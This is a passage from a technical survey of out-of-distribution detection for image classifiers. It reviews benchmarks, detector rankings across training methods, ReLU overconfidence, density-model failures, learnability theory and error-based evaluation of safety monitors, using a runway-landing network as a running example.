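Many researchers use the OpenOOD benchmark to compare detectors. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues report results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1k, with unfamiliar images taken from other collections. Near-OOD images resemble the familiar classes, and far-OOD images are more obviously different. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, other everyday objects are near and handwritten digits are far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for the researchers to judge resemblance this way, so they grouped the other collections by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors therefore score lower on ImageNet's near-OOD sets partly because the researchers defined those sets as the ones detectors found harder.

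Some earlier papers had tuned their detectors on the test images. OpenOOD supplies separate OOD images for tuning, with categories that don't appear in the test. It also has a "full-spectrum" setting, in which a blurred photo of a dog still counts as familiar because "dog" is still the correct label. All the methods had difficulty with this setting. If a landing system's ODD excludes fog, its developers would want the detector to flag a foggy runway, but the full-spectrum benchmark would count that as a mistake.

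FPR@95 also needs care. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positive class, so by their definition it is the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, keep the definition from the first section, in which familiar inputs are the positive class. They tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large classifier with 91.5% accuracy on ImageNet. These are the lowest values for some of the sets:

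| Unfamiliar images | Lowest FPR@95 | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | ViM |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | Mahalanobis++ |
| NINCO | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ |
| Textures | 21.2% | Mahalanobis++ |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | ViM |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ |

The figures overstate the detectors' performance, because each row gives the best of 21 detectors, chosen after the results were known. Another error lowers the scores on Textures and SSB-hard. These datasets contain some images of ImageNet classes, and a detector that correctly accepts them is marked wrong.

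Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 photographs that were in ImageNet's validation set by mistake. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". Since the photographs came through the same collection process as the familiar ones, a detector can't rely on differences in style or camera. They are also unusually hard because human checkers had already accepted each one as a member of the wrong class. The dataset is therefore a severe test of near-OOD detection, and results on it give little indication of how many unfamiliar inputs a detector would miss in ordinary use.

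### Large pretrained models

Recent detectors often take their features from models that others have trained on far larger datasets. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a Mahalanobis distance that needs no class labels to DINOv3, a family of vision models trained without labels. The average AUROC over nine comparisons rises from 0.984 with the smallest version tested to 0.994 with the largest. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that the earlier DINOv2 beats previous methods without any adjustment. Its results got worse on three of four OOD sets after further training on ImageNet.

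The AUROC of 0.994 depends on the test images, so it does not show that the problem is nearly solved. Even with the best of the 21 detectors, the largest DINOv3 model that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested accepted 64.4% of the mislabelled photographs. The model was also trained on about 1.7 billion images, which probably include many of the objects in these tests. If so, those objects are "unfamiliar" only in the sense that they belong to none of the 1,000 classes.

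Vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP can compare an image with words. They convert both into lists of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between the lists measures how well they match. Rozumnyi and colleagues use

a(x, t) = exp(cos(x, t) / 0.01)

for image x and label t. A method called MCM divides each class name's value by the total for all class names and takes the largest share as its score. NegLabel adds negative labels, names of things outside the classes, and computes

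s(x) = Σ_classes a(x, t) / (Σ_classes a(x, t) + Σ_negatives a(x, t)).

A low s(x) marks the image as unfamiliar. For example, if the image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with a single class name and 0.32 with a single negative label, the negative label gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight, and s(x) is 0.12. The method requires only a good list of negative labels, not training images.

The choice of list makes a large difference. For SigLIP2-g, one of the strongest models in the comparison, the best detector without negative labels accepted 71.8% of the mislabelled photographs. Adding 5,000 words from a general dictionary, chosen for being unlike the class names, reduced this to 68.9%. Using 20 lookalikes for each class, suggested by a language model, reduced it to 51.3%. Supplying the correct names of the unfamiliar objects reduced it to 6.0%. The model can therefore separate most of these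 images if it is given the right names. Developers of a landing system could list "motorway", "taxiway" and "canal", but, as with an ODD, they can't know when the list is complete.

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduces three harder benchmarks because scores on the conventional ones no longer distinguished recent methods. No CLIP-based method consistently performed best on all three.

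Most of these tests involve classifying whole photographs, whereas a runway network draws boxes. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes a widely used benchmark for networks that draw boxes. The benchmark scores each box for unfamiliarity and counts every box in the out-of-distribution images as wrong, whether or not it surrounds an unknown object. An unknown object without a box gets no score. On the night photograph where the daytime network drew no box, a detector that scores only boxes could not have flagged anything.

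### How training changes the ranking

A leaderboard usually compares detectors on one or a few trained networks. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested whether the ranking holds when the training method changes. They used 56 checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) of ResNet-50, a common medium-sized classifier, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. They ran 21 detectors on each checkpoint with eight OOD sets, ranging from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images that imitate faults such as sensor failure. They also retuned the detectors' settings for the different checkpoints so that settings chosen for the original network would not bias the comparison.

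The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* gives the results for each checkpoint, averaged over all detectors and OOD sets. Some of them are:

| Training method | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 54.6% | 0.71 |
| Original method | 76.2% | 0.89 |
| AugMix: blends distorted copies of an image | 77.6% | 0.90 |
| CutMix: pastes part of one image into another | 78.6% | 0.80 |
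| timm A2: a modern combination of techniques | 79.9% | 0.87 |
| TorchVision 2: includes CutMix and other techniques | 80.9% | 0.74 |

The most accurate checkpoint has one of the lowest AUROCs. Up to the original network's accuracy, better classifiers tended to have better detectors, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level there was almost no correlation (−0.08), and AugMix slightly improved both accuracy and AUROC. The evidence therefore shows that some training methods harm detection, but not that accuracy itself does. A model's accuracy is also no guide to which methods are harmful. CutMix and TorchVision 2 compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

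Krumpl and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explains. The type of OOD data accounts for 34%, the particular pairing of checkpoint and detector for 21%, and the choice of detector alone for only 7%. SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied widely. Like ReAct, it did best or nearly best on the original network, the kind researchers probably developed it on. GRAM had an average rank of 6.54 and more consistent results.

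The study also separates detecting unfamiliar images from detecting mistakes. On familiar images, the largest softmax probability distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, while nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.63. GRAM was good at recognising unfamiliar images but scored only 0.50 on this task, which is no better than guessing. A developer who picks GRAM from an OOD leaderboard should not expect it to find errors on ordinary approaches.

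Krumpl and colleagues consider the top of an established leaderboard a reasonable guide to choosing a detector for a network trained in the standard way. For a network trained with heavy data augmentation, they recommend either a separate evaluation or a method based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, GRAM or relative Mahalanobis distance. Their main results cover only ResNet-50, though a preliminary test on vision transformers produced similar findings. Rozumnyi and colleagues provide some support from other architectures, where a Mahalanobis score was best on six of their eight classifiers, though by small margins.

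A leaderboard is therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist of detectors, which the developer then has to test on the actual network. Detectors also have to be tested again when the domain changes. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) compared detectors on several benchmarks, including the medical benchmark OpenMIBOOD, and searched for new settings on each benchmark because most of the methods had been developed and tuned on everyday photographs.

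### What a developer should record

Cima and colleagues regard a detector as a safety monitor that needs statistical analysis similar to that of the main function. Another engineer can check that analysis only if the developers have recorded how they obtained the numbers. For a runway network, an invented record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Network | Checkpoint 14, trained with AugMix |
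| Score | Mahalanobis distance, single cloud, last-layer features scaled to length 1 |
| Data for fitting the score | 7,868 training images inside the landing cone |
| Threshold | 41.6, exceeded by 1% of 6,000 held-back images from 300 approaches |
| OOD data for tuning | 2,000 simulated night images |
| Held-out OOD data | 1,000 foggy images, 1,000 with a smeared lens, 1,000 of motorways |
| Result | Share of each held-out set accepted |

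The held-out OOD data should be of a different kind from the tuning data. If the developers tune the detector on half of the foggy images and test it on the other half, they learn only how well it recognises that fog. They should also report results for each kind separately, because an average over fog and motorways depends on how many images of each they collected.

Retraining the network changes its features, so the developers have to fit the score and set the threshold again. If they use results on the held-out images to choose between two detectors, those images become tuning data, so the final test needs new ones.

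## Confident errors that detectors let through

Some confident errors follow from the way networks are built, so engineers can predict them before collecting any test images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier give some class a probability close to 1. A detector that uses only class probabilities will classify such an input as in-distribution.

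### Confidence far from the data

The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs 0. As long as no ReLU in the network switches between these two states, the network computes a linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a, with one row of V and one entry of a for each class. The possible combinations of states divide the input space into a finite number of convex, flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a.

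Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. A straight line can't leave a region without dents and later return to it. Since the number of regions is finite, the input must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. In that region the logit of class k is

α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k is the row of V for that class. The gap between two logits then changes in proportion to α, unless both have exactly the same slope v_k · x. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the probability of the class with the largest slope approaches 1.

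The small network from the section on proofs can serve as an example. Let h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) be the logits of two classes, and scale up the input (0.6, 0.4):

| α | h1 | h2 | Probability of the second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 0.9994 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 19.5 | 0.9999998 |

The same network does not become confident on every input. For (1, 0), both logits end up with the same slope, so the gap never exceeds 0.5 and the probability never exceeds 0.62. A randomly chosen direction has zero probability of behaving exactly like this, which is why the theorem covers "almost any" input. For (−2, −1), both logits stay at 0 and the probability stays at 0.5. Here the network violates the theorem's condition that V must not have two identical rows in any region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally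 trained network violating that condition, unless its output is constant.

ODIN divides the logits by a temperature, but a larger α then gives the same confidence. The energy score would also fail in this example, because the larger logit grows with α. A distance-based detector would flag the scaled input, because h1 and h2 move far from their values on the training data.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. For measurements such as speed, a range check would stop the extreme values. Pixel values already have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, but Hein and colleagues show that scaling images can still produce confident errors. They multiplied images of random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 8.1. After they moved the pixel values back into the permitted range, the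 network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images.

Other designs can guarantee low confidence far from the data. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points xₗ:

f_k(x) = Σₗ w_kl exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²).

Far from every training point, all the bumps are close to 0, so the logits are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues prove that with K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

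r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. For ten classes, with γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep every probability between 9% and 11%. The paper describes finding a similar guarantee for neural networks as a very important open problem.

For ordinary networks, it offers a training method without a guarantee, called ACET. During training, a program takes noise images, searches near each one for the version that gets the highest confidence, and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes there. These are the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

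| Test images | Mean confidence, ordinary training | Mean confidence, ACET | FPR@95, ordinary training | FPR@95, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 82% | 0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.11 | 100% | 1% |
| Street numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 | 78% | 12% |
| CIFAR-100, other everyday objects | 0.76 | 0.76 | 72% | 71% |

The test error on familiar images was slightly lower with ACET, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%. ACET also worked on street numbers, which the network had not seen in training. But it made almost no difference for everyday objects, which resemble the training classes much more closely. The last row matters most for developers of a landing system, because the system is more likely to encounter a motorway than random noise.

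### High density is not familiarity

A density model seems to avoid these problems because it estimates directly how probable an image is under the training distribution. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, a model that computes the density exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers taken from the street. The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher density:

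| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| Street numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single constant colour | 0.589 |

The model assigned a higher density to the street-number images than to its own training images. Each image consists of 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value makes the density of a typical street-number image about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as that of a typical test image. Two other kinds of density model gave the same ordering. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference.

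A bell curve in many dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest where all of them are 0. But the squares of the numbers average 1, so a typical sample lies about √3072 ≈ 55 units from that point, and practically no sample lies close to it. An image at that point would have the highest density but be unlike anything in the training set.

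Nalisnick and colleagues explain the street numbers in a similar way. The pixel values in these images have about the same average as those in CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they lie closer to the centre. Making images greyer reduced the variation further and raised their density. The explanation relies on a crude approximation, worked out for a restricted version of Glow, but for that version it predicts that street numbers will get a higher density than CIFAR-10 images whatever the trained parameter values. A runway camera inside a uniform grey cloud might produce an image that such a model rates as extremely probable.

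Density also depends on how the data are stored. If brightness b is spread evenly between 0 and 1, all values have the same density. If an engineer stores b² instead, the density becomes 1/(2b), and dark images look more probable than bright ones even though the images have not changed. Li and colleagues give another example, a collection with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If cats and dogs are equally common and the model learns how common each breed is, it rates a typical dog as 100 times less probable than a typical cat, but this difference does not help find animals that are neither.

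**Typicality and ratios.** *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes checking whether an input belongs to the model's typical set, where nearly all of its samples lie, instead of looking for high density. In the bell-curve example, this would reject the point at the centre. The method succeeded in many cases where density had failed, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which property one expects to be typical. The centre's distance from 0 is far from typical, but the average of its 3,072 numbers is typical, since that average is close to 0 for most samples.

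Other researchers have kept density models but changed what they measure. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, use a likelihood ratio computed from a single model, and report better results than earlier methods without training on outliers. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, model the density of a classifier's features instead of its pixels. They found that errors, including those on ordinary test images, tended to occur where this density was low. Feature density is therefore useful evidence, but because this is only a tendency, some errors still occur where density is high.

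A density model that fits familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one with a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The density model is also a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but its mean is μ, so it rates an input as less familiar the further it is from μ.

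With μ = 0, the model describes the familiar data perfectly but rates −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar. Yet if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, a value of −2 is about 400 times more likely to be familiar than unfamiliar. The AUROC is Φ(√2)² + (1 − Φ(√2))² = 0.855, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If μ is far below 0, the model describes the familiar data very badly, but the detector rates larger numbers as less familiar, and the AUROC rises to Φ(√2) = 0.921, the highest possible here.

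The benefit depends on where the unfamiliar data are. The same calculation gives these AUROCs if they are centred on −2 instead:

| Centre of the density model | Unfamiliar data centred on 2 | Unfamiliar data centred on −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Far below 0 | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The example shows that the best detector depends on the unfamiliar data, which an accurate description of the familiar data doesn't include. It doesn't show that developers should prefer bad density models, because a developer who didn't know which side to expect unfamiliar data on would do best with the accurate model.

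Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in practice. The Mahalanobis score is based on a density model of a network's features. As they gradually replaced the model's measured covariance with one that treats all features alike, it described ImageNet's features less well but detected unfamiliar classes better. They also tested an ImageNet-trained diffusion model, the type behind many current image generators. It detected photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on images of textures. It could often reconstruct those textures accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them.

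### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues mainly argue that detectors that use a classifier's features or outputs don't test whether an image came from a different distribution. A network trained to separate cars from trucks needs features that differ between the two, but training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If a dog shares the features that indicate a truck, the network will confidently classify it as a truck. The detector checks only whether the features are unusual or whether the network is unsure which class to choose, so it can miss the error.

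The argument also applies to a corner-finding network trained only on images of runways. The network may learn to locate corners by following long, straight edges to their ends. Its training doesn't require it to learn how a runway differs from a motorway.

In the simplest test, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 with about 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. In a second test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks.

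These networks distinguished only two or three classes, so their features were probably unusually narrow. To check larger networks, the researchers tested 14 models on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with three sets of unfamiliar images. The average FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepted, was 66.5% for the largest softmax probability. It was also above 60% for the energy score, the largest logit and the entropy of the class probabilities.

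Ambiguous familiar images also make unfamiliar ones harder to detect. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so uncertainty about the label is reasonable. When the researchers used only such photographs as the familiar set, the AUROC against unfamiliar classes fell to about 0.6. A threshold low enough to accept these photographs also accepts many unfamiliar ones.

**Language.** The same paper tests BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of familiar test data. On sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, FPR@95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for the four scores. A detector that accepted 95% of inputs at random would do equally well. For QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia, the paper's text gives an FPR@95 above 92%, but its table gives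 83% to 88%.

These figures show that the detectors missed a change of source, but they don't show how often BART was wrong. SNLI uses the same three possible answers, so this is covariate shift, and many of BART's answers may have been correct. The image tests are stronger evidence that detectors let errors through, because any label the model gives to an object from a new class is wrong.

### Overlapping features and irrelevant ones

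A detector can fail because its features contain no information about whether an input is familiar, or because it uses the wrong ones. Li and colleagues separate the two causes with an oracle, a linear classifier trained on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images and tested on other images from the same sets. Real detectors don't have examples of the unfamiliar images in advance. The researchers treat the oracle's error, 1 minus its AUROC, as the error that no detector using those features could avoid.

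They then gave the Mahalanobis score some of the same help by finding the main directions in which the features of both kinds of image vary, and keeping the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly the whole gap with the oracle. The features already contained the information needed to tell the two kinds of image apart, but differences in irrelevant directions had hidden it.

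Developers can't simply keep the useful directions, because which ones are useful depends on the unfamiliar images. Directions chosen to detect new ImageNet classes made the same score worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist photographs. A runway detector tuned to reject motorways might likewise become worse at detecting a smeared lens.

Pretraining on larger and more varied collections helps with both problems, since a network that has learned more classes has more features that could reveal a new one. Li and colleagues recommend it for this reason. But the largest DINOv2 model they tested still had an oracle error above 5% on new ImageNet classes, and the best practical detector did worse than the oracle. Across 54 models, detection usually improved with accuracy. The largest jump came in models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that had supplied the "unfamiliar" classes,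 so those models had already been trained on them.

The 5% figure is an estimate, not a proven limit. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary, while a nearest-neighbour detector might separate groups that no flat boundary can. The test also covers only features from one of the last layers, and earlier layers may still hold information that the network later discards. Detectors that use features as well as logits can do much better than the 60% average for logit scores suggests, as ViM did on iNaturalist's plants in the comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues. The classifier's training objective therefore doesn't rule out useful detection, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the features needed to detect a particular unfamiliar object.

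*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint on document classification, responds to Li and colleagues and describes the two sets of findings as complementary. It examines a detector that switches off parts of a network and records how the network's internal representation of an input changes. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated the two with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector that lacked such examples did as well. For one newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the AUROC was 0.88 with examples and between 0.51 and 0.60 without them. These results support the claim that detectors often fail to find information that is present.

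Balachandran also found a failure caused by the test itself. A detector for scanned documents had scored an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, on office memos that were supposed to be unfamiliar. But memos were in both the network's training data and the data that defined "familiar", so accepting them was correct. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911. An AUROC well below 0.5 is a reason to check the test data before concluding that the detector failed.

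### Remedies and their costs

Developers could try changing the training loss to give the network better features. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared four losses on a small standard network. Ordinary cross-entropy gave the most consistent detection overall, though the others were competitive in some settings. Combining features with logits didn't reliably help either. Li and colleagues found that two such combinations, ViM and a simple sum of two scores, did better than either score alone on textures, but not consistently on other datasets.

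Ensembles and similar methods measure how much uncertainty remains about the network's parameters. More training data reduces that uncertainty, and unlimited data would eliminate it, even though unfamiliar objects would still exist. Li and colleagues trained the last layer of a network to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the uncertainty in its parameters. As they added training images, detection of unfamiliar objects got worse and approached that of a single network with fixed parameters. An ensemble can still help when data are scarce, but collecting more runway images may not make it better at flagging motorways as unfamiliar.

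Outlier exposure adds the missing examples, but it can make the model worse at its main task. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with outliers from a larger collection of photographs. Outlier exposure improved detection for most new kinds of object, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also reduced accuracy on familiar images. Under covariate shift, such as fog, blur or photographs from another source, accuracy fell by over 10%.

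That loss may occur because outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about a wide range of images, some of which resemble altered versions of familiar ones. Developers who used it in a landing system meant to work in thin fog would give up correct outputs to reject objects that the aircraft may seldom meet.

Li and colleagues say that the most natural way to correct the mismatch is to add a class for everything else. They trained a network on two ordinary classes, keyboards and porcupines, and an extra class of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

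This result limits what an "anything else" class can do, but it supports detectors with a narrower purpose. Developers of a landing system can collect thousands of images of each runway lookalike they know of, such as motorways. A classifier trained on these images can learn which features matter. In driving, as Li and colleagues point out, the unfamiliar object may be different every time. A landing approach is more restricted, so even an incomplete list of lookalikes could cover more of what the camera will record.

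### What theory rules out

No detector can guarantee good performance on every kind of unfamiliar input. Any fixed detector scores some image as more familiar than most training images. A camera stuck on that image would produce a distribution very different from the training distribution, yet the detector's AUROC on it would be below 0.5. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about which unfamiliar inputs can occur.

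*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the group's 2022 conference paper and works out which assumptions are sufficient for detection to be learnable. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets ever closer to the best detector in a given family as the number of examples grows. The rate of improvement must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

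If every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is allowed, detection is not learnable for any family of detectors that offers a real choice. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose the same blurred grey strip makes up 10% of familiar images and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and a share α of all inputs is unfamiliar. Accepting the strip causes errors on 0.4α of all inputs, while rejecting it causes errors on 0.1(1 − α), so rejecting is better if α is above 0.2. A detector can estimate the 10% from familiar examples, but not the 40% or α, so it cannot determine which choice is better however many familiar examples it has.

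AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so measuring success by it removes α from the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that learning is still impossible if every distribution is allowed. The Gaussian example gives some idea why. With the same familiar data, the best ranking for unfamiliar data centred on 2 is the worst of the three in the table for unfamiliar data centred on −2.

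Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result, which holds even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. It applies to a family of detectors if the family has a finite VC dimension, every input is flagged by at least one detector in the family, and there is no finite limit on how many inputs a detector can accept. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can divide into "familiar" and "unfamiliar" in every possible way, and it is generally finite for networks of a fixed size. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally means that enough examples will lead to a good classifier. It does not ensure a good detector here, because unfamiliar inputs can lie in gaps between the familiar examples.

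The positive results restrict what can occur:

| Assumption | What Fang and colleagues prove |
|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, and the detector is a fully connected network | Detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and then the network must be large enough |
| There are finitely many possible familiar distributions, and inputs are bounded | Detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, one detector can be nearly the best on familiar inputs and on all allowed unfamiliar inputs at once |

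Digital images satisfy the first assumption's finite limit, but this helps little in practice. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible small colour images with 3,072 values of 256 levels each. In the simplest case, with a single familiar class, the theorem also requires the family to include almost every possible way of dividing these images.

The second row is closer to practice, where developers have one set of familiar data and can list the unfamiliar inputs they expect. If some detector in the family could accept the runways and reject everything on the list, an algorithm exists whose extra error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n with n familiar examples. The developers still have to find that algorithm, and the result doesn't cover objects missing from their list. Fang and colleagues also conclude that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content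 and style, but they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) calls the earlier theory highly pessimistic. When it relaxes the requirement that a single rate of learning hold for every distribution, several of the negative results become positive. The theory therefore allows for detectors that work well in a particular setting, which fits the mixed experimental results. However, the number of examples needed can now depend on the distribution, so a developer who doesn't know the distribution may not know when there are enough.

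### Errors that leave no trace in the features

If two inputs have identical features in a network, a detector that uses only those features must give them the same score. The network also gives them the same output, since it computes its output from those features. If the right answers differ, the network is wrong about at least one of them, and no formula or threshold can reveal which. Features are rarely identical in practice, but the same difficulty arises when the features of inputs the network gets wrong overlap with those of inputs it gets right.

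The table lists errors of this kind and cases where the features are ordinary because the fault lies outside the network. Detecting each one requires information from another source.

| Type of error | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A new object has the features of a known class | A dog that a network for aeroplanes, cats and trucks takes for a cat | A second model trained on more kinds of object |
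| The network ignores a detail that changes the answer | Two positions of the runway's far end that produce the same features | A sharper image, or a network trained to use that detail |
| Two situations produce the same image | A distant motorway with the outline of a runway | Satellite navigation and a runway database |
| The right answer depends on something outside the image | Which of two parallel runways the aircraft should use | The flight plan |
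| The training labels contain a consistent mistake | Corner positions calculated with a badly calibrated instrument | Labels from an independent measurement |
| The camera has moved, but its images still look ordinary | A slightly loosened mount that shifts the runway in every image | Comparison with a known aircraft position |

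## Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Developers of a runway network want a monitor that rejects wrong outputs and accepts right ones, and testing whether it flags unfamiliar images doesn't measure this directly. Guérin and colleagues argue that developers should grade monitors on the network's actual errors. This usually takes no extra data, because most benchmark images already have labels and developers only have to run the network and compare its outputs with them.

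To find out how much the choice matters, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every OOD image and accepts every familiar one. Nobody can build such a detector, but researchers can imitate one in a test because they know which collection each image came from. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or a collection of street numbers. The OOD sets contained images of new classes, images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and images altered by adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to make a network fail. Pairing 27 OOD sets with two networks gave 54 scenarios.

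Even when the OOD images showed new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors, missing those on familiar images. With altered and attacked images, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct outputs. For example, strong brightening cut the accuracy of the first section's classifier from 93.7% to 55.2%. Given 100 brightened images and 100 ordinary ones, the perfect detector rejects all the brightened ones, including 55 correct outputs, and accepts about 6 errors on the ordinary ones.

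Unfamiliar images are probably much rarer in normal use than in these tests, so the detector would catch a smaller share of the errors. If 1 image in 100 shows a new class, the same network makes about 6.2 errors on the 99 familiar images and 1 on the new one. A perfect OOD detector would catch only 14% of these errors.

The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which accepts an image only if its features lie inside boxes drawn around those of the training images. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no clear lead at catching OOD images. The researchers set the other monitors' thresholds to maximize F1 score, a balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms. Developers can't tune thresholds this way for errors they haven't seen.

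If a monitor is judged by the errors it catches, the training images that the network gets wrong (127 out of 50,000 in one case) should not help define what is safe. Leaving them out when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and about 68% of its rejections were still errors.

Error-based grades apply only to one network and one set of test images, and retraining can change them. It can also be reasonable to reject a correct output. Nobody has shown how accurate the network is outside the ODD, so a correct output there is little evidence that the next one will be correct.

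### Coverage and risk

Several groups of researchers try to catch a classifier's mistakes, but they use different tests, so their methods are rarely compared with each other. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared methods from all these groups under one protocol. Their measure came from selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer.

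A selective classifier accepts an output if its confidence score reaches a threshold. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk as

selective risk = (share of all inputs that are accepted errors) / coverage.

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage. The area under it, AURC, is the average risk over all thresholds, so lower is better. AURC depends on how often the classifier is wrong and on how well the score ranks its errors.

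AUROC measures only the ranking, so it can be misleading when a method also changes the classifier. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, had a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than averaging the probabilities from several runs with different units switched off. But averaging made the classifier more accurate and had a better AURC on both datasets.

Jaeger and colleagues tested the methods on familiar images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. No published method beat the simple softmax baselines across this range. These are some results for a vision transformer, with AURC as a percentage:

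| Test | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images of wild animals | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| New varieties of known classes (BREEDS) | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 with new classes from TinyImageNet | 20.8% | 18.5% |
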